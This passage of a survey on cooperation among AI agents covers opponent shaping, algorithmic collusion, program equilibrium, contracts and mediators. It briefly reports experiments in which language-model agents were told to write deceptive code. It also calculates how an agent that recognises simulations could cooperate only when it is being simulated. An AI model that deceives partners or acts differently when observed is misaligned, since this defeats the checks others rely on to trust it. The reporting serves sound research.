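A naive learner lowers r, because rewarding B costs it 0.8q for each unit of r. But each unit of r also adds 1.6 to B's incentive to cooperate, and A gains 2 − 0.8r for each unit by which q rises. A LOLA agent therefore changes r in proportion to

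−0.8q + η × 1.6 × (2 − 0.8r).

When q = 1/2 and r = 0, this is −0.4 + 3.2η, so A starts to reward cooperation if η is above 1/8. A still lowers p, because cooperating after a defection gives B no reason to cooperate. With a high r and a low p, A plays close to tit-for-tat.

Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in Foerster and colleagues' experiments. LOLA also earned the highest average payoff in a tournament of learning algorithms, and its agents cooperated in a more complex grid game. Each agent gained by switching from naive learning to LOLA, so a company would have a selfish reason to use it.

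The basic LOLA method needs B's parameters, which a rival company would be unlikely to share, but Foerster and colleagues showed that A can instead estimate B's strategy from B's behaviour. A deeper problem is that LOLA assumes the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) tries to correct this.

This can leave both agents worse off. Suppose the purchasing agents choose amounts of traffic x and y, and each gets twice its own traffic minus the square of the total. When x + y = 1, neither gains by changing its amount alone. But a LOLA agent expects that if it sends more, the other will learn to send less. Both therefore send more, and with η = 0.1 they settle at a total of 1.25. If they split that equally, each gets about −0.31 instead of 0. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) showed that LOLA can push agents away from equilibria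 like this, and blended LOLA with a more cautious method that has stronger guarantees of convergence.

### From extortion to cooperation

Later methods don't need a formula for B's next step. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) trains an agent over periods long enough to include many of its partner's updates, so the agent experiences how its behaviour affects the partner's learning. When this agent was paired with M-FOS, an earlier agent of a similar type, they earned average rewards of 0.850 and 0.853, so neither was exploiting the other.

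*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) summarises an explanation of how agents that can manipulate each other's learning can end up cooperating. The explanation begins with extortion, the most profitable way to treat a naive learner. At δ = 0.8, suppose A cooperates with probability 0.7 after B cooperates, and never after B defects. Each time B cooperates, it gives up 1 and can expect 0.8 × 0.7 × 2 = 1.12 in return, so it learns to always cooperate. From the second round on, B gets 1.4 a round and A gets 2.3. If both agents try to extort each other, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more, and they can learn to cooperate fully. Agents need to train with naive learners to discover extortion, and with other extorters to move from extortion to cooperation.

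*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) reduced this kind of influence to a simpler rule. An action's advantage for an agent is how much better it is than what the agent would normally expect in that situation. The rule multiplies the sum of A's recent advantages by the advantage that A's next action would have for B. If A has been doing better than expected, it becomes more likely to choose actions that help B, and if it has been doing worse, actions that hurt B. Duque and colleagues proved that earlier methods for shaping an opponent's learning do this implicitly.

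The rule may owe some of its success to a bias towards cooperation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) used the rule to train simulated investors, which learned to share the cost of reducing climate risk, while ordinary learners invested too much and didn't coordinate. But the paper also argues that the rule strongly favours cooperation from the start, at least with a common way of estimating advantages. To the extent that this bias produced the results, they are weaker evidence that selfish agents discover reciprocity for themselves.

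### Working out who the partner is

Weis and colleagues used much more ordinary training to get agents to cooperate. Their agents were small sequence models, which can adapt to a partner during a game without changing their parameters. Language models have the same ability, known as in-context learning.

Each agent played games of 100 rounds. Half the games were against another learning agent and half were against a simple program with random probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it had. The researchers tried a standard learning algorithm and one of their own, in which the agent predicts how the game will unfold and favours moves with higher predicted payoffs. Agents learned to cooperate with both algorithms.

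The agents learned to defect if they trained only against another learning agent, or if the researchers identified each partner at the start so that the agents didn't need to work out its strategy. Weis and colleagues then studied the steps of the process separately. An agent trained only against the random programs learned to identify its partner's strategy and adapt to it within a game. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. When two such extorters trained against each other, both became more cooperative.

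The experiment is good evidence that this mechanism works only if agents are uncertain about their partners, but it covers one game and small networks. The games also had a known last round, and Weis and colleagues relied on their networks being too simple to exploit it.

They suggest that language models might learn to cooperate in the same way, since these models already learn in context and have trained on varied behaviour. The language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* had the same background and were still greedy, so it doesn't seem to be enough without varied partners during reinforcement learning.

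### Where learning can settle

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that two agents in a repeated game can learn to play almost as they would in some Nash equilibrium. Each agent starts with beliefs about the other's strategy, updates them by the rules of probability and always makes its best reply given those beliefs. The beliefs can be far from the truth, provided they don't rule out anything that could happen. In time, each agent predicts the other's moves almost perfectly.

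The equilibrium that learning agents reach may be a bad one. Suppose δ = 0.8 and each agent thinks the other will either follow grim trigger or always defect. Each will follow grim trigger itself only if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the other will. If both put that chance at 30%, they cooperate throughout. If both put it at 20%, they defect forever, and each takes the other's defections as confirmation that the other always defects.

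*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) studies algorithms that developers use in practice. One is Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the total payoff from taking each action in each situation, where a situation is the record of the last few rounds. After every round, the agent moves its estimate for the action it just took in that situation part of the way towards the payoff it received plus δ times its highest estimate for the next situation.

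Suppose both purchasing agents cooperate only if both cooperated in the last round. At δ = 0.8, the correct estimates are:

| Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 10 | 7 |
| Anything else | 4 | 5 |

This is a strict equilibrium, because an agent that departs from it in any situation does worse. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues proved that if both agents start with estimates close enough to those of a strict subgame perfect equilibrium, and learn in small enough steps, their preferred actions will very probably keep matching it. They proved a similar result for a family of methods that adjust strategies directly. When agents are patient, strict equilibria with limited memory can come close to almost any payoffs that the folk theorem allows, so learning can sustain nearly all of those payoffs.

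Permanent defection is also a strict equilibrium, with values of 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting in every situation, so the theorem applies to it too. The theorem shows that agents tend to stay at an equilibrium once they are near it. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues go further when they conclude that standard algorithms are prone to discover collusive equilibria, because they leave open how often untrained agents get near each equilibrium.

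The result also excludes some of the best strategies for coping with mistakes. At its highest safe rate of forgiveness, generous tit-for-tat leaves the other agent indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so the equilibrium isn't strict. When agents have only private evidence, many equilibria require them to track more than a learner with limited memory can.

### Mistakes that a partner never forgets

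Robert Loftin and Frans Oliehoek showed in 2022 that no learning method can keep an agent's regret small against every adaptive partner if it can't see the partner's full strategy. Regret here means the gap between the agent's payoff and the best it could have earned in hindsight, allowing for how its partner would have responded.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, proved a related result with a simple example. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points a round, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4. The partner sees A's first move, then repeats one action forever. Some partners cooperate only if A opens by cooperating, and others only if A opens by defecting. A can't know which kind it faces, and in the worst case the opening it is more likely to choose is the wrong one. A then averages at most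 2.5 points a round, when the right opening would have earned it at least 3.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem allows a wrong belief at the start to end cooperation for good. Suppose B follows grim trigger, but A thinks B will probably defect and so defects first. B defects from then on, A predicts this correctly, and the two have reached an equilibrium. A never ruled out grim trigger, so the theorem holds. Yet in a long game A gets about 1 a round when it could have had 2, so its regret keeps growing. The theorem of Askenazi-Golan and colleagues avoids this by assuming that both agents follow suitable learning rules and start near the equilibrium. Loftin and Oliehoek's result allows for any partner and counts the payoff lost to a bad start.

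Liu and colleagues asked which partners an agent can learn to deal with. They first replaced the usual measure, external regret, which holds the partner's moves fixed, with one that lets the partner respond. If two tit-for-tat players cooperate for 100 rounds on the reference table, each has an external regret of 100, because defecting against the same moves would have earned it 3 in every round instead of 2. An algorithm that keeps external regret low must therefore learn to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. When the partner can respond, each player's regret is only 1, from not defecting in the last round.

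Under the new measure, an agent can keep its regret low only if events long ago have little effect on what its partner does now. The strategies that the agent compares itself with must also depend little on the distant past, and they mustn't change too quickly. This is another argument for forgiveness, because a learner can't recover from the first defection if its partner never forgets it.

The conditions are demanding, though. For two players, the guarantee for the simplest efficient algorithm holds only if B's probability of taking either action never differs by more than a factor of 8/7 between histories. B's chance of cooperating could then rise from about 47% to 53% when A cooperates. On the reference table, it would have to rise by at least 50 percentage points to make cooperation worthwhile, even in a very long game. A second algorithm allows B to respond more strongly, but only if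 B changes its strategy slowly. In the experiments, agents reached the better equilibrium more often when they minimised a simplified version of the new regret, but the game was a stag hunt, so the results don't show that agents would find cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Which equilibrium learning selects

In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) study which equilibrium agents will reach when many are possible. In their model, each agent has a belief about the other's strategy and plays close to its best reply for many rounds. It then tests the belief against what it observed. If the belief fails, the agent picks a new one at random.

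If the belief passes, the agent usually keeps it, but sometimes picks a new one anyway. The chance of this is ξ raised to the power f(v), where ξ is a small number and f(v) is a score that rises with the agent's payoff v. Agents that are doing well therefore experiment less. If the score is simply the average payoff per round and ξ = 0.01, three of the possible agreements between the purchasing agents compare as follows:

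| Agreement | Average payoffs (A, B) | Chance that A experiments | Chance that B experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 1, 1 | 1% | 1% |
| A floods the service two rounds in five | 2.4, 1.2 | 0.0016% | 0.4% |
| Both always cooperate | 2, 2 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The agent with the lowest score is the most likely to upset an agreement. Wang and Wu proved that as ξ approaches zero, the agents spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria where the lowest score is as high as possible. For patient agents on the reference table, that means mutual cooperation. Letting agents remember more rounds never reduces the lowest score in the equilibria that learning selects. The same process leads competing firms to collude.

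Askenazi-Golan and colleagues showed that many equilibria are stable once agents are near them. Wang and Wu later showed that a developer can influence which equilibrium the agents reach through the rule for experimenting. If A's developer gives A a lower score for the same payoff, A experiments more, and learning shifts towards equilibria that give A a higher payoff. Companies might therefore want to score their own agents this way.

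This rule is very different from naive learning, and the theorem assumes that every agent follows it. The agents also need a model of the game and must coordinate when to play, test and restart. With two agents and two actions each, remembering ten rounds gives each agent more than a million situations to plan for. Wang and Wu leave a decentralised, more scalable version to future research.

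## Commitment by letting others read the program

Repetition, reputation and learning work only when agents play more than once. If two companies let their agents read each other's code, the agents may be able to keep an agreement in a single round, because each can base its move on the other's code.

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the players get the matching payoffs from the reference table. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium of this game, in which neither player can raise its payoff by submitting a different program.

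### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both purchasing companies submit this program, each gets 2. If B's company submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so B's company has no reason to switch. The threat to defect is credible even without a later round because neither company can change its program after seeing the other's.

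*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates a folk theorem that Tennenholtz proved for program games. In equilibrium, players can get any payoffs they could reach by randomising independently, as long as each gets at least its minmax level. The players don't need to be patient, because they play only one round. But as in repeated play, there are many equilibria, including unfair agreements and mutual defection.

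Comparing texts is also brittle. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the programs defect against each other. Two developers who want their programs to cooperate would have to agree on every character in advance.

### Cooperating on proof

Mihály Bárász and colleagues described a sturdier program, FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when the other program will too.

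Two FairBots cooperate with each other, which is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. That depends on what the other can prove, and so on, in what looks like an endless regress that leaves both defecting. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. If there is a proof of P, FairBot's search finds it, so FairBot cooperates and P is true. The proof system can establish this from FairBot's code, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P".
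2. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P.
3. There is therefore a proof of P. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. The system can then also prove that S is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of P, so P is true by step 1. This argument shows that if S is provable, then P, which is what S states. So the system can prove S, and P follows.

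A real program can't search forever. Critch proved a version of the theorem for searches that stop at a maximum proof length, and showed that two FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. It sounds more trusting than FairBot but does worse. Löb's theorem applies to it with the two moves swapped, so two CupodBots defect against each other. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used the same symmetry to work out what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

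On the reference table, the row program earns the following against each column program:

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Always defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would score one more point by defecting. Bárász and colleagues' PrudentBot gets that point because it cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. This extra condition is harder to prove, because it can require showing that the other program's own search for a proof will fail.

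### Cooperating after a simulation

A program could run the other program to see what it does, instead of proving what it will do. But if A's program first runs B's, and B's first runs A's, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so at ε = 0.2 the chain lasts five runs on average. The last run cooperates and every earlier run copies that move, so both programs cooperate.

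ε can't be too large, or defecting against the program becomes profitable. Suppose A uses it and B's program cooperates against it with probability q. A cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, so B expects

1 − q + 2[ε + (1 − ε)q] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

B does best by always cooperating if ε is at most 1/2. At ε = 0.2, B gets 2 by cooperating and 1.4 by defecting.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round, and each further layer is another round, which follows with probability 1 − ε. Setting δ = 1 − ε turns the condition ε ≤ 1/2 into δ ≥ 1/2, the threshold for repeated play. A defector's average payoff against tit-for-tat, 3(1 − δ) + δ, likewise becomes 1 + 2ε. Oesterheld also shows how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way. The programs' threat to retaliate is credible, unlike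 a tit-for-tat player's, because nobody can change a program after submitting it.

Unlike programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, these programs can cooperate with programs built on another principle. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it certainly cooperates if FairBot does. Löb's theorem then implies that both cooperate. PrudentBot also cooperates if it is written to tolerate the ε chance that the simulating program cooperates with a defector. Two developers therefore don't have to choose the same method, but both must choose one of this kind.

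### Three or more players

Simulation may never end when a third player joins. If every program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. At ε = 0.2 that is 1.6, so the expected number of runs reaches about 110 at the tenth level.

Each program could simulate just one of the others, chosen at random, but then it may not have enough information to determine which one to punish. Suppose A's program simulates C's, which floods the quotation service. C's program may have cheated, or it may have been punishing B's for flooding the service in a deeper simulation whose results A's program didn't receive.

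Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by letting all the programs read the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it moves at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the list, so that the simulated programs act as if they were in earlier rounds. The depth of the simulations can't exceed the original count, so the process ends. Each program also gets a full history of the imaginary rounds, which shows who defected first.

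With this shared list, players can sustain any feasible payoffs strictly above their minmax levels. In Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem, players need to be rewarded for punishing others, but those rewards are unnecessary here because the programs carry out punishments automatically.

Cooper and colleagues proved that, without a shared list, simulation can't sustain every payoff that comparing texts can. In games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects of each player's move, their programs still sustain all of these payoffs except those exactly at the minmax level. The reference game is one of these games, since cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

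### When language models write the programs

A language model can also read a program's code and judge what the program will probably do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

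With the payoffs in the reference table, that accuracy could be enough to make cooperating worthwhile. Suppose A cooperates when it judges that B's program will cooperate, and is right with probability r. If B submits a cooperative program instead of a defecting one, it gives up 1 but raises A's chance of cooperating from 1 − r to r, which is worth 2(2r − 1) to B. B gains if r is above 75%. But nobody wrote the test programs to fool a language model, and a company could try many versions of a defecting program until it found one that A misread as cooperative.

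Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi K2, an openly available model, write programs to play against each other. Each agent rewrote its program ten times, after seeing the other's previous code and the results. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote code meant to mislead, but they didn't substantially outperform their opponents. In a simulation of the prisoner's dilemma where types with higher payoffs became more common, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

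This is weak evidence for program equilibrium, because each program played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and could cooperate without reading any code. The agents seem to have noticed this, since their first programs relied on the opponent's code the most and later ones mostly responded to the opponent's moves, as tit-for-tat does.

### How much of the program must be visible

Duclaux and colleagues studied one-round games with a library of eight simple programs, including the four in the table above. They used Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, to prove what each pair would do. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but the checker accepts only valid proofs, so people mainly need to trust the definitions. The outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved question about how long a proof must be to show that a search will fail.

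Duclaux and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth 2 more than mutual defection, instead of 1 more as in the reference table. When programs could read each other fully, there were equilibria with full cooperation, partial cooperation and no cooperation. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chose FairBot with a probability of at least one in nine. They also simulated populations in which more successful programs spread. All of these populations ended up cooperating fully, or about 96% of them if the unsolved question has the opposite answer to the one they assumed.

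They then gave each program only the probability that it faced each possible opponent. A program cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing a program it would cooperate with. The researchers measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. When programs required a probability of at least 80%, no equilibrium had any cooperation at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. These figures are for information based on how the programs behave. Programs that required only 50% needed a transparency of 0.14, and those that required certainty needed full transparency.

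The threshold may be sharp largely because the library is small, whereas a company can write any program, including one designed to look like FairBot.

### Similarity as a partial view

A single score for how similar two programs are reveals even less. Duclaux and colleagues describe a 2023 theory by Caspar Oesterheld and others in which each player submits a rule that turns this score into a move. Suppose both companies submit "cooperate if the score is high enough". Two programs with this rule pass the test with probability h, while a program that always defects passes with probability l when paired with one that follows the rule. Following the rule is worth 1 + h and always defecting is worth 1 + 2l, so a company gains nothing by always defecting if h is at least 2l. The score also has to detect programs that defect only occasionally.

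In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models similarity scores from 0% to 100% before a single prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven of ten trials, and never at higher scores.

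Many models treated the score as the chance that the partner would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. If that chance is b, cooperating is worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 1/2. (The threshold of three quarters in the introduction assumed that a partner who didn't match would do the opposite.)

The researchers then told five of the models what the score was based on, such as answers to moral dilemmas, a personality test or difficult exam questions. The basis made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when the score came from coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B largely ignored random scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when a random score reached 100%.

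The results with real scores depended heavily on how the researchers calculated them. When the scores were based on agreement on the exam questions, they were low, and the models averaged a payoff of 1.02, barely more than under mutual defection. When the scores were based on agreement on moral dilemmas, the models averaged 1.73. When the models instead rated each other's exam answers and reasoning, they gave much higher scores and averaged 1.62.

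These experiments don't test the 2023 theory, in which a company that submits a defecting program risks a lower score. In the experiments, the score was fixed before the models chose, so a model could defect at 100% similarity and still keep its score. The models that cooperated did so because they took their own choice as evidence of their partner's. That reasoning doesn't protect them against a partner that reasons differently.

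Some evidence links similarity to cooperation even when agents aren't told a similarity score. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* reports that, among 276 pairs of language models, those with more similar internal representations cooperated more.

### When the program is a neural network

The behaviour of a purchasing agent built on a language model depends on billions of numerical weights, its company's instructions and everything it has read so far, so no short source code determines what it will do. Lin, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) that feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computation, and that the weights describe behaviour poorly anyway. Cooper and colleagues note that proofs about such a network may be impossible.

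Hidden instructions are a problem even if the model is public. Suppose each company can rewrite its agent's instructions without the other noticing. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can always make such undetectable changes, equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs produce only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game. On the reference table, that means mutual defection.

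Simulation works better because nobody has to understand the network. But the simulation has to include the agent's real instructions and context, and the agent must not be able to tell that it is being simulated. Suppose B's agent recognises a simulation with probability d and cooperates only when it does. A's simulating program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)d, and B profits if this probability is above 1/2. At ε = 0.2, B needs to recognise just over 37.5% of simulations.

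The companies could instead make the commitment in ordinary code that controls the network. Each agent's requests could pass through a short program that enforces the limit of fifty a minute if the other company's program does the same. FairBot's logic would apply to these two programs even if the models behind them are opaque. The companies would still need a guarantee that the code they read is the code that runs, and that no requests bypass it. The quotation service could provide that guarantee by running both programs itself.

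## Contracts, mediators and paid exit

If the quotation service can run both companies' programs, it can also enforce a simpler rule, under which an agent that floods the service pays the other agent's company. Neither company then has to read any code. This rule is a contract, meaning an agreed, enforced payment between players that depends on what they do.

### Paying for a breach

Suppose a defector pays the other player t. The reference table becomes:

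| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| **A defects** | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

If both defect, the two payments cancel out. A gains 1 but loses t by defecting, whatever B does, so cooperation is dominant when t exceeds 1. Both agents then cooperate and nobody pays anything. Each company gets 2 instead of 1, so both have a reason to sign, even if they will never meet again.

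The contract takes effect only if both companies sign. This makes it a conditional commitment of the kind that Dafoe and colleagues recommended.

A contract can work even with an unreliable log if the payment is large enough. Suppose the log flags 90% of agents that flood the service, but also wrongly flags 10% of agents that hold back. Flooding then raises A's chance of having to pay by 80 percentage points, so the payment t has to exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25. Agents that hold back will sometimes pay each other by mistake, but these payments cancel out on average, so false alarms cause no net loss, whereas false alarms that trigger mutual defection do.

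Paying the victim gives it an incentive to fake a breach, as penance does. The companies could remove this incentive by sending the money to a third party. Each honest agent would then lose about 0.125 points a round to false alarms at t = 1.25.

### Promises that need no acceptance

Each company could promise to pay the other for cooperating, instead of signing a joint contract. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied what happens when players make such promises before a game. The promises are public, binding and free to make, and they can depend on what everybody does. Jackson and Wilkie found that players often fail to reach an efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could gain without someone else losing. Many economists, following Ronald Coase, would expect them to reach one.

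In one of their examples, two people each decide whether to contribute to something that both will use:

| | B contributes | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **A doesn't** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose A and B each promise to pay the other 2 for contributing. If both contribute, the payments cancel and neither gains by holding back. But A can do better by promising instead to return anything B pays it, which cancels B's promise, and to pay B 1.1 for contributing. A then does best by not contributing. B still contributes, because it gets −1 + 1.1 = 0.1, slightly more than the 0 it would get by holding back, and A keeps 4 − 1.1 = 2.9.

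B can do the same to any promise that A makes. A fixed pair of promises is therefore stable only if it gives each player nearly 3. No outcome gives the two players more than 4 in total, so no fixed pair is stable. Contracts that would produce an efficient outcome are available, but each player prefers to use its promises to change the game in its own favor. Jackson and Wilkie showed that promises can even do harm, by leaving only inefficient equilibria in a game that had an efficient one without them.

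With the payoffs in the reference table, promises of 1 each can just barely hold. If A pays B just over 1 to cooperate while A defects, A keeps just under 2, which is no better than mutual cooperation. If a lone defector got 3.5 instead of 3, A could keep nearly 2.5 this way, and the promises would fail.

When both companies have to sign, A can propose new terms, but B can reject them. Jackson and Wilkie suggested that where promises fail, we should expect people to develop institutions such as limits on side payments or binding third-party adjudication. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, two players who take turns making binding offers can sustain more of a certain type of efficiency than players who make them simultaneously.

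### Contracts between learning agents

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, let reinforcement learning agents agree to a contract before playing a game. One agent proposes the contract, and the others accept or reject it. If they accept, the environment automatically transfers reward between the agents whenever the contract requires it. Otherwise, they play the original game.

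Christoffersen and colleagues proved that when one agent can propose a contract to the others, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total payoff, provided that the agents can observe everything and choose from a rich enough range of contracts. The proposer only has to leave the others as well off as they would be without a contract and can keep the rest, so it earns most when the total is largest.

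The theorem doesn't guarantee a fair division. On the reference table, A could propose a heavy penalty for defection, plus a payment of 0.9 from B to A when both cooperate. A would get 2.9 and B would get 1.1, which is still more than the 1 B gets without a contract. A platform could choose the proposer by coin flip, so that each company gets 2 on average.

The researchers trained agents on the reference table with 3 subtracted from every payoff, on a public-goods game and on simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources. They report that standard learning algorithms found socially optimal behaviour once agents could sign contracts. However, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) point out in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the method fixes the condition for payment in advance, and the agents learn only the amount.

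With this type of contract, the researchers have to work out which behaviour does the damage. *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used such contracts with language models in a game where apples grow faster near other apples. An agent paid a charge for eating an apple that had fewer than four others nearby. The models chose the size of the charge but didn't have to discover that eating isolated apples was the problem. They did worse when they had to decide more of the terms.

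### Handing the decision to a mediator

A mediator is a third party to which players may hand their decision, and which acts by a publicly known rule. Suppose the quotation service offers to send requests on behalf of either purchasing agent. If both delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that one. The payoffs are:

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
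| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

A always earns more by delegating than by cooperating on its own. Compared with defecting, A earns the same by delegating if B acts for itself, and 1 more if B delegates. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it never does worse than any other choice and sometimes does better. Neither agent has to pay a penalty, and the mediator needs no power over an agent that doesn't delegate.

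Because the dominance is only weak, mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If A expects B to defect, A has nothing to gain or lose by delegating, so even a small fee could deter it. If the mediator charges 0.1, delegating is worthwhile only if B is more than 10% likely to delegate too.

The mediator also has to control everything the agent does in the game. If A could delegate one account to the mediator and flood the service from another, it would benefit from B's restraint while showing none of its own.

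Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory of mediators in a 2009 paper. According to Ivanov and colleagues, they proved that every symmetric game, where all players are in the same position, has a mediator that maximises the total payoff and makes it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate to it. They also studied agreements that are harder to achieve because they must withstand defections by groups.

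In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a "commitment folk theorem" for two players who can make their commitments depend on each other's. The players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each at least its minmax level. Either player may choose to play without committing.

#### Mediators that learn

Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator alongside the agents. In their simplest version, the mediator maximised the total payoff of the agents that delegated to it. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, agents almost always defected without a mediator, but delegated about 96% of the time when they had one. The mediator learned the rule in the table above without being given it.

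This simple mediator failed with three players. Each could keep or contribute 1 unit, and the game doubled the contributions and shared them equally among all three. If two players delegated, the mediator contributed for both. The third player then gained 4/3 by staying out and only 1 by joining, so it stayed out.

Ivanov and colleagues therefore added two constraints. An agent that delegates must do at least as well as it would by leaving, and an agent outside must do no better than it would by joining. In the three-player game, the best mediator that meets these constraints contributes on behalf of a pair with probability 3/4. The outsider then gains 3/4 × 4/3 = 1, which is no more than it would gain by joining. Training produced a mediator with a probability of about 77%. With 10 or 25 agents, the simple mediator achieved almost none of the possible gain, while the constrained one achieved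 over 80%.

The constraints also limit how far a mediator can sacrifice one agent for the others. Ivanov and colleagues took the reference table and gave B an extra option, in which A gets 5 and B gets nothing. The simple mediator chose this option because its total of 5 is higher than the 4 from mutual cooperation, so B refused to delegate. The constrained mediator learned to choose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and sacrifice B the other 40%. This gave B an expected payoff of about 1.2, just enough to make delegating better than mutual defection. Even with the constraints, a mediator that maximises the total can leave one party with very little of the gain.

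In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator can punish an agent that doesn't delegate without harming the one that does, because defecting is the delegating agent's best move anyway. In other games, the mediator may have to harm the agents it represents to punish an outsider. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proposed a mediator that doesn't punish outsiders. It looks for actions that improve the results for some delegating agents without making any of them worse off. In their experiments, it greatly increased total payoffs. When it had incorrect information about the agents' preferences, results fell to roughly the same level as without the mediator.

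A mediator can achieve more when each decision to delegate lasts longer. In one of Ivanov and colleagues' games, cooperation in the first round left one agent 1 point worse off than mutual defection, but gained it 2 points in the second. This agent delegated in the first round only about 1% of the time when agents could decide each round, but 99% of the time when a single decision covered both rounds.

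### What a contract can't cover

Contracts and mediators work only on what somebody can specify and check. The best limit for the purchasing agents might be thirty requests a minute on busy days and eighty on quiet days. If nobody can prove what kind of day it is, the companies have to choose one limit for both, and it will sometimes be wrong.

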